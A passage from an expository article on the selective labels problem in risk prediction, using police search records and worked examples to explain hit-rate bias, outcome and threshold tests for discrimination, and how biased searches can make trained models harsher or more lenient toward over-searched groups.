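# Selective labels in risk prediction: how biased search decisions shape the outcome data that algorithms learn from

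## How a search decision creates the outcome record

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict. Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for people about whom a decision-maker took a particular action. Police learn whether a driver is carrying drugs only if an officer searches the driver or the car, and a court learns whether a defendant would skip trial only if a judge releases the defendant beforehand. Developers therefore train a model of who carries contraband on people whom officers chose to search, but its users apply it to everyone, including the sort of person officers usually let go without a search.

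Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) gave the problem its current name in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their main example was bail, where they wanted to know whether a model predicts missed court dates better than a judge does, when outcomes are recorded only for defendants the judge released. Their method, called contraction, uses differences between decision-makers to answer this. Statisticians and lenders had faced the same problem decades earlier. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, prove that the correction for non-random samples that the economist James Heckman published in the 1970s is a special case of their model. Credit scorers, who see repayment only from applicants the lender accepted, call their version reject inference. Balachandar and colleagues also list hiring, tax auditing, government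 inspections and wildlife protection among the affected fields. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, sees the central problem as the fact that the data for judging a new decision system come from the old system it is meant to improve.

### From the street to the file

Suppose an officer in California pulls a car over at eleven at night for a broken taillight. A state law, the Racial and Identity Profiling Act of 2015 (RIPA), requires the officer to report the stop. The California Department of Justice's *2024 RIPA Dataset* (2025) describes the roughly 200 columns of the resulting public file. They include the time, place and type of traffic violation, and the driver's race, age and gender as the officer perceives them. The driver's hands are shaking and he keeps glancing at the back seat, but the file has no column for this behavior.

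The officer now decides whether to search. If she searches and finds a pistol, she marks the firearm column. If she searches and finds nothing, she marks "none". If she lets the driver go with a warning, without searching, nobody learns whether the car held contraband. Most of the row is still filled in, but it lacks the outcome needed to train a contraband model.

Officers neither searched nor frisked anyone in most of California's recorded stops, about 4.87 million in 2025. The Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board's *2027 Annual RIPA Report Stop Data Section Draft* (2026) counts 5,487,275 stops that year, of which 616,046, or 11.23%, involved a search or a frisk.

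The file loses most of its outcomes at the search decision, but it loses some earlier. California counts any detention as a stop, but counts other interactions only if the officer conducts a search. If an officer chats with a pedestrian without detaining them, the encounter is therefore recorded only if the officer goes on to search them, for example by consent. The file has neither features nor outcomes for people whom officers spoke to but did not detain or search.

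New York has had a similar gap. The civil-liberties group NYCLU (2019) noted that the city's police did not have to report the lowest level of encounter, in which an officer asks somebody for information. The NYPD's *Stop, Question and Frisk Data* page now also offers a file on Level II encounters, the step between such a request and a formal stop. These earlier stages matter more in New York than in California because New York officers searched or frisked 77% of the people they formally stopped from 2022 to 2024, according to NYCLU's *Stop-and-Frisk Data*. Most of the selection therefore happens in the choice of whom to stop, and few outcomes are missing after that.

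The label can also be wrong even when a search takes place. A frisk is a pat-down of outer clothing to check for a weapon, so it can miss pills in a sock. In the California figures for 2025, officers found something in 22% to 30% of full searches, depending on the person's perceived race, but in at most 13% of frisks for any group. A model that treats unsuccessful frisks and unsuccessful full searches alike as "searched, nothing found" mixes labels of quite different quality. Officers can also miss or plant items. Most of the theory assumes that a search correctly shows whether the person was carrying anything illegal.

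In the California file, the columns giving the basis for a search can be blank, but the column "contraband or evidence discovered: none" takes only yes or no. It has no separate value for "nobody looked", so a stop without a search presumably carries the same "none" as a search that found nothing. An analyst has to remember to check the search columns to tell the two apart. Outright errors are a much smaller problem. In 2024 the state found 106 rows with a search and no basis for it, and 50 with a basis and no search, among some five million stops.

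The data on officers' reasons are less complete than the data on outcomes. "Odor of contraband" is one of the listed bases for a search and seems like an excellent predictor, but officers record it only when they search, so nobody knows how many unsearched cars smelled of cannabis. Officers don't have to give any basis for a frisk. San Francisco, following the state, also leaves officers' written narratives of why they made a stop out of its public file, according to SF Digital Services' *Police Department Stop Data*. When an officer selects several reasons, the file does not show which existed at the outset and which came up during the stop, according to DataSF's *Police Department Stop Data*, so an analyst cannot always tell what the officer knew at the time of the decision.

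### Notation

The standard notation for police searches follows Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, who built an economic model of a prejudiced police force and the algorithm that learns from it. For each person:

- Y is 1 if the person is carrying contraband and 0 if not.
- X stands for the recorded features: age, place, time, and whatever else the analyst can see.
- U stands for the unrecorded information, which the officer saw or knew and the analyst does not have.
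- S, the search decision, is 1 if the officer searched the person and 0 if not. The analyst sees Y only when S = 1.

(Rambachan and Roth give race its own letter, R, because they vary how the police treat each group.)

Whether a variable belongs to X or U depends on the dataset. New York's stop forms record the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object". Rambachan and Roth hid that column from their model so that it could serve as U in a simulation.

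The target population is everyone to whom the model will be applied, whether or not an officer searched them. If the model will advise officers during stops, the target population is everyone they stop. If it will advise them whom to stop, the target population is everyone on the street. Both cases are difficult, but the second is harder because stop records leave out most of those people.

### A thousand stops

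Suppose police stop 1,000 people whose recorded features, including age, street corner and hour, are identical. An officer sees that 200 of them show a suspicious sign that is not recorded. Of those 200, 40% carry contraband, compared with 5% of the other 800.

| | People | Carrying contraband | Rate | Does the officer search? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign | 200 | 80 | 40% | Yes |
| No sign | 800 | 40 | 5% | No |
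| Everyone | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | |

The officer searches the 200 and finds contraband on 80. Her hit rate, which *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) defines as the proportion of searches that turn up contraband, is 40%. All 200 have features x, so a model trained on her searches predicts 40% for anyone with those features, when the correct prediction is 12%.

In Rambachan and Roth's model, an officer searches when the chance of contraband, given everything she can see, reaches some threshold. An officer with no prejudice would make exactly these searches at any threshold above 5% and up to 40%. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because after a million such stops the prediction model would still predict 40%, with less statistical uncertainty.

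The true rate is an average over the people she searched and the people she let go:

P(Y=1 | X=x) = P(S=1 | X=x) × P(Y=1 | X=x, S=1) + P(S=0 | X=x) × P(Y=1 | X=x, S=0)

0.12 = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05

From the file, an analyst can calculate that officers searched 20% of stops, left 80% unsearched, and found contraband in 40% of searches. The file doesn't contain the 5% contraband rate among unsearched stops, and its records would be the same if that rate were 0% or 50%. An analyst who treats every unsearched stop as "no contraband" in effect sets the rate to 0% and gets 80 finds in 1,000 stops, or 8%.

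Two assumptions would rescue the analyst. The first is that outcomes are missing at random: among people with the same recorded features, those whom officers searched carry contraband exactly as often as those whom they did not. In symbols,

P(Y=1 | X=x, S=1) = P(Y=1 | X=x, S=0).

In the example this compares 40% with 5%, so it fails badly. It fails because the sign influences whom the officer searches and also predicts who has contraband. If the officer had instead picked 200 of the 1,000 people by lottery, she would on average have searched 40 with the sign and 160 without it. She would have found contraband on 16 and 8 of them, respectively, and recorded a hit rate of 24 in 200, which is the true 12%.

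The second assumption is overlap: people with every combination of recorded features had some chance of being searched. In symbols,

P(S=1 | X=x) > 0 for every x in the target population.

Without overlap, the file has no outcomes for some kinds of people. Rambachan and Roth also need a version of overlap, because their model's prediction for people with features x is an average over searched people with those features, which is undefined if none of them were searched. Overlap holds in the example because the officer searches a fifth of the people with features x.

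Better record-keeping alone would not solve this problem. Suppose the department adds a column for the sign. The 1,000 people now fall into two groups with different recorded features, and the officer's decision no longer depends on anything missing from the data. But she searched everyone with the sign and nobody without it. The model can now correctly estimate a 40% chance of contraband for people with the sign, but it has no outcome data on the other 800. Recording the reason for the search has removed the hidden selection. It has also removed the overlap, because neither group contains both searched and unsearched people. To learn about the 800, the department would need some officers to search a few of them, or outside information about how often such people carry contraband.

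An analyst can check overlap more fully than missing at random. Overlap concerns X and S, which are on file for every recorded stop, so a table of search rates will show where it fails. The data alone cannot confirm missing at random, because it concerns the outcomes of people who were not searched. An analyst who relies on it is therefore making an assumption about how officers make decisions.

### Finding a fact and changing an outcome

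The outcome Y, such as whether there is a pistol under the seat, is fixed before the officer decides whether to search, and the search only reveals it. Many medical tests work the same way. Balachandar and colleagues write the doctor's decision to test as T and start from the inequality p(Y | T=1, X) ≠ p(Y | T=0, X). This means outcomes are not missing at random given the recorded data X, because doctors notice signs such as pain and pallor that never reach the database. The study's data cover 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those had a breast cancer diagnosis. Published incidence figures imply a rate of about 2% for all such women. From these rounded figures, the rate among untested women would be roughly 1%, a third of the rate among tested women.

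Unlike a search, which reveals whether a person already has contraband, releasing a defendant on bail creates the opportunity to miss a court date. If the judge orders detention, the defendant cannot miss the date, and the label the model needs is what would have happened if the judge had released the defendant. The same is true of loans, since an applicant whom the bank turned down has no loan to default on. Medical treatment goes further, because it changes an outcome that would have occurred in some form anyway.

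*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sorts prediction tasks by whether the decision influences the outcome, and places selective labels only among the tasks where it does. This fits bail and lending but not searches, where the decision does not change Y, only whether anyone sees it. The scheme still helps separate two purposes that a counterfactual label can serve. A bank deciding whom to lend to wants to know what would happen if it made the loan, whereas a school deciding whom to tutor wants to know what would happen without tutoring, and therefore lacks the relevant outcome for students it tutored in the past.

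Police can collect some of the missing labels by searching a few more of the people they would otherwise let go, within legal limits. Courts can't do the same for a defendant who has already been jailed until trial, because no one can go back and release that person. The missing outcome may not be a single quantity either. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists a judge's options before trial: release without conditions, release under supervision or other conditions, money bail, or detention. A defendant's risk if released depends on the type of release, and a model trained on everyone who got out learns a blend of these risks, weighted by how often past judges used each type.

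Searches mostly avoid this problem. Searching a car doesn't change what was in it, but years of heavy searching might change what people are willing to carry. Rambachan and Roth assume in a footnote that it does not. If it does, the hit rates in old records reflect behavior that earlier searches had already changed.

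## What hit rates among searched people say about everyone else

In the example of the thousand stops, a model trained on the officer's searches predicts 40% where the truth is 12%. The size of this error follows from the earlier formula that splits the true rate into searched and unsearched people. A model trained only on searches estimates the hit rate, E[Y | x, S=1]. (Y is either 0 or 1, so its average E[Y | x] is the same thing as P(Y=1 | x).) Subtracting the true rate from the hit rate, and using the fact that the two search probabilities add up to one, gives the error:

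E[Y | x, S=1] − E[Y | x] = P(S=0 | x) × (E[Y | x, S=1] − E[Y | x, S=0])

The error is the share of people the officers did not search, multiplied by the carrying rate among searched people minus the rate among unsearched people. In the example, this is 0.8 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.28, the difference between 40% and 12%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) uses the same relation but subtracts the searched rate from the unsearched rate.

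### When the error is large, and which way it goes

The error is zero if officers search everyone with features x, or if searched and unsearched people with those features carry contraband equally often (the missing-at-random assumption). It is largest when officers search few people and are good at picking the ones who carry contraband.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) covers 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments. Officers searched 4.1% of the drivers and found contraband in 29% of the searches. Because they searched so few drivers, the hit rate could be far from the rate among all stopped drivers. Nobody knows how often the unsearched drivers carried contraband, but if 5% did, the hit rate overstates the rate among all stopped drivers by 0.959 × 0.24, or 23 percentage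 points. At New York's 77% rate of searches and frisks, the same gap between searched and unsearched people would produce an error of about 5.5 points.

Whether the model overstates or understates risk among people who weren't searched depends on how well the officers' unrecorded information predicted contraband. If it helped them pick out people with contraband, the model's predictions are too high. If their hunches were no better than chance, this error disappears. The predictions are too low if the people they searched were carrying less often than similar people they let go. That could happen if officers treat nervousness as suspicious while practiced smugglers stay calm, or if people with something to hide refuse to consent to a search. Bail and lending models usually err in this direction too, because judges release defendants who look safe and lenders accept applicants who look likely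 to repay. A model trained on those people will tend to understate the risk of the rest.

Because the error varies with x, the model can also rank people incorrectly. Suppose officers at a second street corner choose whom to search by lottery and find contraband on 15% of those searched, which is an accurate estimate for everyone at that corner. The model ranks people at the first corner (40%) far above those at the second (15%), although people at the second corner carry contraband slightly more often (15% against 12%).

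### The error that remains when data are missing at random

If outcomes are missing at random, the error above does not arise, but a model can still go wrong because the searched people may have a different mix of recorded features from the target population. Statisticians call this difference covariate shift when the relation between features and outcomes is the same in both populations.

Suppose police stop 1,000 people in each of three age groups and choose by lottery whom to search within each group. They search far fewer of the older people.

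| Age | Stopped | Searched | Contraband found | True rate | Straight-line model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 20 | 1,000 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 8.3% |
| 20 to 40 | 1,000 | 400 | 80 | 20% | 13.3% |
| Over 40 | 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 18.3% |

A model that estimates a separate rate for each age group gets all three rates right. The last column shows the predictions from a straight line fitted across the three groups by least squares. The 800 younger people make the line slope upward, so it gives the over-40s the highest predicted risk, although their actual risk is tied for the lowest. Had officers searched all three groups at the same rate, the best line would have been flat at 10%. That line would also be wrong for every group, but its average squared error over all 3,000 people would be about a third smaller.

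The example is a simple case of a result that the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira published in 2000. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues explain in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) that if the true relation lies within the family of models the analyst is fitting, ordinary fitting finds it whatever the mix of people in the training data. If it lies outside, as when the analyst fits straight lines to a curve, ordinary fitting finds the best approximation for the training mix, which can be poor for the target population. They extend the result to kernel ridge regression, a method whose flexibility the analyst can vary widely. Greater flexibility reduces the problem because it brings the model family closer to containing the true relation.

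*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, when the model family contains the truth, unweighted fitting needs less data than reweighting the sample to resemble the target population. A more flexible model does not, however, reduce the error from unrecorded information. In the thousand stops, 40% is the correct estimate for the searched people in the training data, so a more flexible model would produce it too.

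### Why a test on searched people looks fine

Developers normally check a model on held-out data, meaning cases they kept out of training. With selective labels, the held-out cases with known outcomes also come from searches. Of the people searched in the thousand stops, 40% were carrying contraband and the model predicts 40%, so it appears perfectly calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. But across all thousand stops, only 12% of people were carrying contraband.

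Comparisons between models can come out backwards as well. A common score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, where lower is better. Compare the model that predicts 40% with one that predicts the true 12%:

| Prediction | Score on searched people | Score on all 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| 12% | 0.318 | 0.106 |

A developer who tests the models on searched people would reject the better one. The flawed model also scores better on the full population than on searched people, so the test can overstate a model's error and still lead the developer to choose the wrong model.

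De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, looked for this kind of failure in 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers decide which calls to investigate, and the outcome, whether the county places the child outside the home within two years, is known only for those calls. The team built a partly artificial version of the data in which workers correctly screened out every call except those they were almost certain to investigate. A model trained on the investigated calls did very poorly on part of its range, but this showed only when the test set included screened-out calls. On the real data, test sets with and without screened-out calls gave about the same results. The team thinks this is probably because workers were confident about screening out only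 a small number of calls, so adding those changed little.

Estimates of a model's error can be wrong even when recorded features fully explain who has a label. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, used records from American intensive-care units, where a test result exists only if a clinician ordered the test. In one experiment, they simulated outcomes so that older patients had higher risk and were less likely to have a label, then estimated how a model trained at one hospital would perform at others. A method that adjusted for differences between the hospitals' patients, but not for who had a label, overstated the model's error, and did so more as labeling depended more strongly on patients' features. Their own method, which adjusts for both, was the most accurate. When they let an unrecorded variable influence both labeling and outcomes, every method they tried,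 including their own, became steadily more biased.

No adjustment of this kind recovers the missing outcomes. In neurology, treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes using standard measures to evaluate predictions for patients whose outcomes are certain, and comparing predictions for the rest with experts' guesses about what would have happened. These guesses are imperfect, but they cover the patients whom the standard test leaves out.

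### The outcome test

Economists compare hit rates between groups to learn whether officers require the same evidence before searching each group, not to estimate how many people carry contraband. Prejudice against a group here means a lower search threshold, so officers search its members on weaker evidence.

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test to detect discrimination, using lending as his example. If a bank holds everyone to the same standard, the minority applicants it accepts should repay about as often as the white applicants. If they repay more often, the bank is probably holding them to a higher standard. For searches the direction reverses, so a lower hit rate for one group suggests that officers search its members on weaker evidence. The benchmark test instead compares how often officers search each group, which misleads if one group carries contraband more often.

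Both tests have the advantage of needing only the outcomes that exist. In North Carolina, officers searched 5.4% of Black drivers and 3.1% of white drivers, and found contraband in 29% and 32% of those searches, so the two tests agree. They conflict for Asian drivers, whom officers searched less often than white drivers (1.7%) but found with contraband in a smaller share of those searches (26%).

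### Infra-marginality

The outcome test is also flawed. The search threshold is the risk of the marginal person, who only just warrants a search, but a hit rate is an average over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it. Two groups can therefore face the same threshold and have different hit rates, a problem called infra-marginality.

The thousand people from before are group A. In group B, 200 of 1,000 people also show the suspicious sign, but for them it means a 25% chance of carrying contraband instead of 40%. The other 800 again have a 5% chance. An officer who searches anyone with at least a 20% chance, regardless of group, will search 200 people from each, with hit rates of 40% and 25%. The outcome test wrongly indicates that she is prejudiced against group B. Reading the hit rates as carrying rates would also be a mistake, because 12% of group A and 9% of group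 B carry contraband, a difference of 3 points rather than 15.

Simoiu and colleagues suggest that nervousness might mean less in one group than in another. Innocent people who expect discrimination may act nervously around police, which makes them harder to tell apart from people with something to hide. The paper also constructs two situations involving "red" and "blue" drivers. Each group's search rate and hit rate are the same in both situations, but the discrimination runs in opposite directions. In one, officers apply a threshold of 30% to red drivers and 35% to blue drivers. In the other, the thresholds are 30% and 25%. No test that uses only search rates and hit rates can tell these two situations apart without a further assumption.

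For each race in each department, the threshold test estimates a search threshold and a curve describing how risk varies among stopped drivers. This requires three numbers per group, but the data provide only two, the search rate and the hit rate. The test therefore assumes that the curves have a particular mathematical shape and vary across races and departments in a regular way. On the North Carolina data, it estimated average thresholds of 15% for white drivers, 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers.

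In Raleigh, the outcome test and the threshold test, which makes an extra assumption, give opposite results. Officers there found contraband on 16% of the Black drivers they searched and 13% of the white drivers, so the outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimated search thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain, but they think the threshold test is more likely to be right, partly because stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to end in a search based on seeing suspected contraband. Such searches succeed about half the time, which would raise the hit rate for Black drivers even if the threshold stayed the same.

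The threshold test's reliability depends on how well its assumed risk curves fit. Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, ran the test separately on New York stops made in daylight and in darkness, using only evening hours that are light in summer and dark in winter. A group's risk should not depend on whether it is dark at a given hour, but the two runs produced very different risk curves for the same groups. Yuan and Ye changed the test so that each group has the same risk curve in daylight and darkness, and the threshold cannot be higher in darkness. In simulations, their version detected more of the biased precincts than the standard test but estimated the thresholds less accurately.

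### The robust outcome test

In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) combine the two older tests to avoid estimating risk curves. Their robust outcome test indicates discrimination against a group only if officers search its members more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. Any other combination counts as inconclusive.

The proof requires that, as risk rises, a given group's share of the people at each risk level only rises or only falls. This is the monotone likelihood ratio property. It implies that one group is higher-risk in the sense that, at any common threshold, officers would search a larger share of its members and find contraband on a larger share of those they searched.

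- If the group that officers search more, with less success, is the higher-risk group, an equal or higher threshold for it would have produced a hit rate at least as high as the other group's. Its hit rate is lower, so its threshold must be lower.
- If it is the lower-risk group, an equal or higher threshold would have produced a search rate no higher than the other group's. Its search rate is higher, so again its threshold must be lower.

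When the two older tests agree, an analyst can trust their shared conclusion without knowing which case applies, because at least one of the tests is right in every case.

The two groups in the previous example show how the guarantee can fail. With 200 searches in each group, the robust test is correctly inconclusive. If 250 people in group B show the sign instead of 200, still with a 25% chance each, the officer searches group B more often and with less success. Her threshold is still 20% for everyone, so the test wrongly indicates discrimination. Group B makes up nearly half of the people at 5% risk, all of those at 25% and none of those at 40%, so its share rises and then falls as risk increases. Gaebler and Goel acknowledge that the test can fail where officers can judge one group much more easily than another. The nervousness that Simoiu and colleagues describe could create that situation,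 since it would add innocent people to the people officers search.

Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million police stops from 2022, collected under California's stop-reporting law. They excluded consensual encounters, stops in schools and stops prompted by a known warrant, parole or probation. They kept only the 56 agencies with at least 1,000 stops each of Black, Hispanic and white people. The test indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test would have found bias against white people, compared with Black people, in about a third of the agencies, which conflicts with most earlier research. A positive result doesn't show intent. The published version, *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (2025), notes that decision-makers can also apply a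 lower threshold because they unintentionally misjudge one group's risk.

### Does the check on the robust test suffer from selective labels?

To test whether the monotone likelihood ratio property holds in policing, Gaebler and Goel needed the distribution of risk among everyone police stop. They built a model to predict weapon possession from New York's stop-and-frisk records. They trained and tested it on about 800,000 stops from 2008 to 2010 in which officers frisked the person, using 33 recorded features that officers knew before the frisk. They then applied it to all of the roughly 1.1 million stops from 2011 and 2012, including those without a frisk.

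The model learned the rate at which frisks found weapons, so its predictions for everyone stopped contain the selective labels error derived above. It separated armed from unarmed people well on held-out data (an AUC of 79%, where 50% is guessing), and its predictions were reasonably well calibrated for all but the riskiest 1% or so. But the held-out stops were also frisks, so those results can't reveal the error. Gaebler and Goel say they observe only a proxy for the true outcome and their risk estimates are approximate.

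Missing features may be a bigger problem than missing labels. The monotone likelihood ratio property concerns risk as the officer sees it, including unrecorded information, but the model has only the recorded features. If a nervous manner is a strong clue in one group and a weak one in another, the property can fail among the officers' own judgments and still appear to hold in the model's estimates. The simulations have the same weakness because Gaebler and Goel ran them on the estimated risks, applying many combinations of thresholds. The robust test was nearly always right when it indicated discrimination, while the ordinary outcome test often pointed to the wrong group. This is good evidence that modest departures from the property do little harm, provided that the estimated risks resemble the real ones.

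None of this affects the proof, and the California results use no risk model. But the policing evidence for the key assumption comes from a model trained on people whom officers had chosen to frisk, which predicted whether New York pedestrians a decade earlier were carrying weapons.

### Drivers whose recorded race changes

*Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (Gera and Pierson, 2024) describes a test for bias that does not use contraband outcomes. State patrol officers in Arizona, Colorado and Texas record a driver's race as they perceive it, and researchers can use the records to follow one driver across several stops. Of the drivers with more than one stop, 9% had their race recorded inconsistently, most often as white at one stop and Hispanic at another. This group included 54,170 drivers and 157,755 stops.

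Gera and Pierson compared each driver only with themselves, by giving every driver a separate baseline search rate. A driver was 0.4 percentage points more likely to be searched when the officer recorded them as Hispanic than when the officer recorded them as white (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.5). This difference is about a quarter of the sample's average search rate of 1.7%.

A driver's permanent traits can't explain the difference in this comparison, so the only competing explanations are things that change between stops and affect both the recorded race and the chance of a search. For example, Hispanic officers might be more likely both to perceive a driver as Hispanic and to search. The estimate stayed similar after Gera and Pierson accounted for the individual officer, the county, and the date and time. A search also gives an officer longer to look at the driver, which might change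 the recorded race. In Arizona, the only one of the three states that records how long a stop lasts, the difference was still 0.6 points after Gera and Pierson accounted for duration.

Some officers may still settle on a driver's race after deciding to search, though people usually judge race very quickly. Gera and Pierson point out that this would also be troubling, since it would mean that being searched made a driver look Hispanic to the officer. If officers deliberately recorded minority drivers as white when searching them, the measured bias would be too small.

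The comparison uses search decisions, which the file records for every stop, so the missing contraband outcomes cannot distort it. But the drivers are an unusual group, and the result may not apply to people whose race officers always record the same way. The test also cannot separate two kinds of discrimination. Officers may have applied a lower threshold for searching drivers they saw as Hispanic, or believed those drivers were more likely to be carrying contraband.

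## When biased searches make a model harsher or more lenient toward the over-searched group

A lower search threshold for one group, which the outcome test and its successors try to detect, also changes the data from which a model learns about that group. Rambachan and Roth mathematically tested the folk wisdom of "bias in, bias out", the title of law professor Sandra Mayson's 2018 article on risk assessment in criminal justice, and found that it depends on what the model is trained to predict. If developers train it on contraband outcomes from past searches, more prejudice against a group leads to lower predicted risk for that group, which is called bias reversal. With two other common labels, more prejudice leads to higher predicted risk, which is called bias inheritance.

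### Prejudice as a lower threshold

In Rambachan and Roth's model, an officer gains 1 from a search that finds contraband and pays a cost c for every search. Without prejudice, she searches anyone whose chance of carrying contraband is at least c. Prejudice against the group R = 1 gives her an extra gain τ (the Greek letter tau) from searching its members, whether or not she finds anything. Her expected gain from a search is then E[Y | X, U, R] + τR − c, and she searches whenever this is zero or more:

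S = 1 if E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR, and otherwise S = 0.

U is again the unrecorded information. Her search threshold is c for the group R = 0 and c − τ for the group R = 1. If c is 20% and τ is 15 percentage points, she searches members of the first group once their risk reaches 20% and members of the second once it reaches 5%.

Economists call this taste-based discrimination, but the extra gain could come from dislike of the group, from its members being easier to search, or from a mistaken belief about them.

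Rambachan and Roth leave out the difficulties of estimating from limited data, so the model's prediction is the average label among people in the training data with the same features and race.

### Why more prejudice lowers the predicted risk

Suppose a comparison group (R = 0) and a targeted group (R = 1) are each like the thousand people in the running example, with 200 who show the suspicious sign (40% risk) and 800 who do not (5% risk). The officer searches people in the comparison group if their risk is at least 20%, so she searches only the 200 with the sign. Her threshold for the targeted group is 5%, so she searches all 1,000.

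The proof of bias reversal begins by splitting each person's risk into two parts. The first, μ(x, r), is the average risk of everyone in group r with recorded features x, which is 12% for both groups here. The second, U*, is what the unrecorded information adds to or subtracts from that average, which is +28 percentage points for people with the sign and −7 for people without it.

The officer's rule then becomes a cutoff on U* alone. She searches if U* ≥ T, where

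T = c − τR − μ(x, r).

For the comparison group, T is 20 − 12 = 8 points, so only people with the sign qualify. For the targeted group, T is 20 − 15 − 12 = −7 points, so everyone qualifies.

The model predicts the hit rate among searched people, which is the group's average risk plus the average of U* among those above the cutoff:

E[Y | x, r, S=1] = μ(x, r) + E[U* | x, r, U* ≥ T].

In the comparison group this is 12 + 28 = 40%. In the targeted group it is 12 + 0 = 12%, because U* averages zero over a whole group.

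As τ rises, the cutoff T falls for the targeted group, and everyone who newly qualifies has a lower U* than everyone who qualified before. Adding them lowers the average or leaves it unchanged. The comparison group's prediction stays the same because R = 0 there, so its cutoff doesn't contain τ. This is Rambachan and Roth's Theorem 1. The decline need not be steady. In the example, nobody new qualifies when τ is 5 or 10 points, so the prediction for the targeted group stays at 40% until τ reaches 15.

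Suppose the department now uses the model's predictions to search anyone whose risk is at least 20%. It would search all 1,000 people in the comparison group and nobody in the targeted group, although the correct prediction for both is 12%. The model's prediction is correct for the targeted group only because officers searched 800 more of its members and found nothing on 760 of them.

The proof assumes nothing about how risk is distributed in either group, so it also applies when the groups differ in risk. It does require the officer to have useful unrecorded information. If she saw only the recorded information, U* would be zero for everyone, the hit rate at any threshold would equal the average risk, and prejudice would have no effect on this model.

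### Two labels that carry the prejudice over

A developer may instead train on the search decision S, using everyone who was stopped, to predict whom officers would search. A third option is to predict Y × S, which is 1 if officers searched the person and found contraband. Everyone who was stopped has this label, because unsearched people get a 0.

| Label | Training data | Comparison group | Targeted group |
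| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contraband found (Y) | Searched people | 40% | 12% |
| Searched (S) | Everyone stopped | 20% | 100% |
| Searched and contraband found (Y × S) | Everyone stopped | 8% | 12% |
| True risk | | 12% | 12% |

Rambachan and Roth prove that both alternatives lead to bias inheritance (Theorems 2 and 3 in their 2019 paper, Theorems 3 and 4 in the 2020 version). For S, the prediction is the share of people whose risk reaches c − τ, which cannot shrink as the threshold falls. For Y × S, the prediction is the sum of those people's risks divided by the size of the whole group. Lowering the threshold can only add people to the sum, and nobody's risk is negative, so the prediction cannot fall.

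When developers train on Y among searched people, prejudice changes who is in the training data but leaves each label correct. Training on S or Y × S includes everyone, but prejudice changes the labels. Both effects can occur even if officers have no unrecorded information. An officer who sees only the recorded features and searches one group more will still produce higher values of S and Y × S for that group.

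Y × S cannot overstate risk on average, because it counts only contraband that officers found. The more people officers search, the closer it gets to the true risk. In the example, the model predicts the targeted group's risk correctly and understates the comparison group's by a third. The officers' prejudice therefore makes the model too lenient toward the group they searched less.

Models trained on human decisions are common in hiring and have a long history. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a program that a British medical school built in the 1980s to sort applications, trained on files from earlier years. The people who chose students in those years were apparently biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their choices. This matches the result for S. But the article also states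 that a system trained on a biased sample will reproduce the bias, and Theorem 1 shows that this need not happen if the outcomes in the sample are correct. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) had argued informally that the choice of outcome and training data determines whether discrimination gets into an algorithm.

Records from Texas show how far apart the three labels can be in practice. Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, studied about 5 million speeding stops by the state's highway patrol from 2009 to 2015. A model with race as its only feature would predict the averages in this table:

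| Label | Black drivers | Hispanic drivers | White drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contraband found, among searched drivers | 33.0% | 24.9% | 36.5% |
| Searched, among all drivers | 2.20% | 1.23% | 0.76% |
| Searched and contraband found, among all drivers | 0.73% | 0.31% | 0.28% |

A model trained on the first label would rate white drivers the riskiest, while one trained on the second or third would rate Black drivers 2.9 or 2.6 times as risky as white drivers. These figures cannot show which ranking is more accurate, because troopers did not search about 99% of the drivers.

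If the label is a stand-in for the real outcome, adding features can also make the model worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, discuss models that predict arrest because developers can't observe crime. They show that a developer should drop a feature if, given the other features, it is positively correlated with the stand-in and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse. Location can meet this condition, because police make more arrests where they deploy more officers. The same could happen when the label is Y × S, which would be high in a heavily searched neighborhood even if its residents carried contraband slightly less often than similar people elsewhere.

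### Disparate censorship in medicine

Counting unexamined people as negative is common in medicine. Many models that predict sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, use a definition based partly on laboratory results, so untested patients count as healthy. Researchers defend the practice by arguing that a model trained only on tested patients might apply to just a small fraction of patients.

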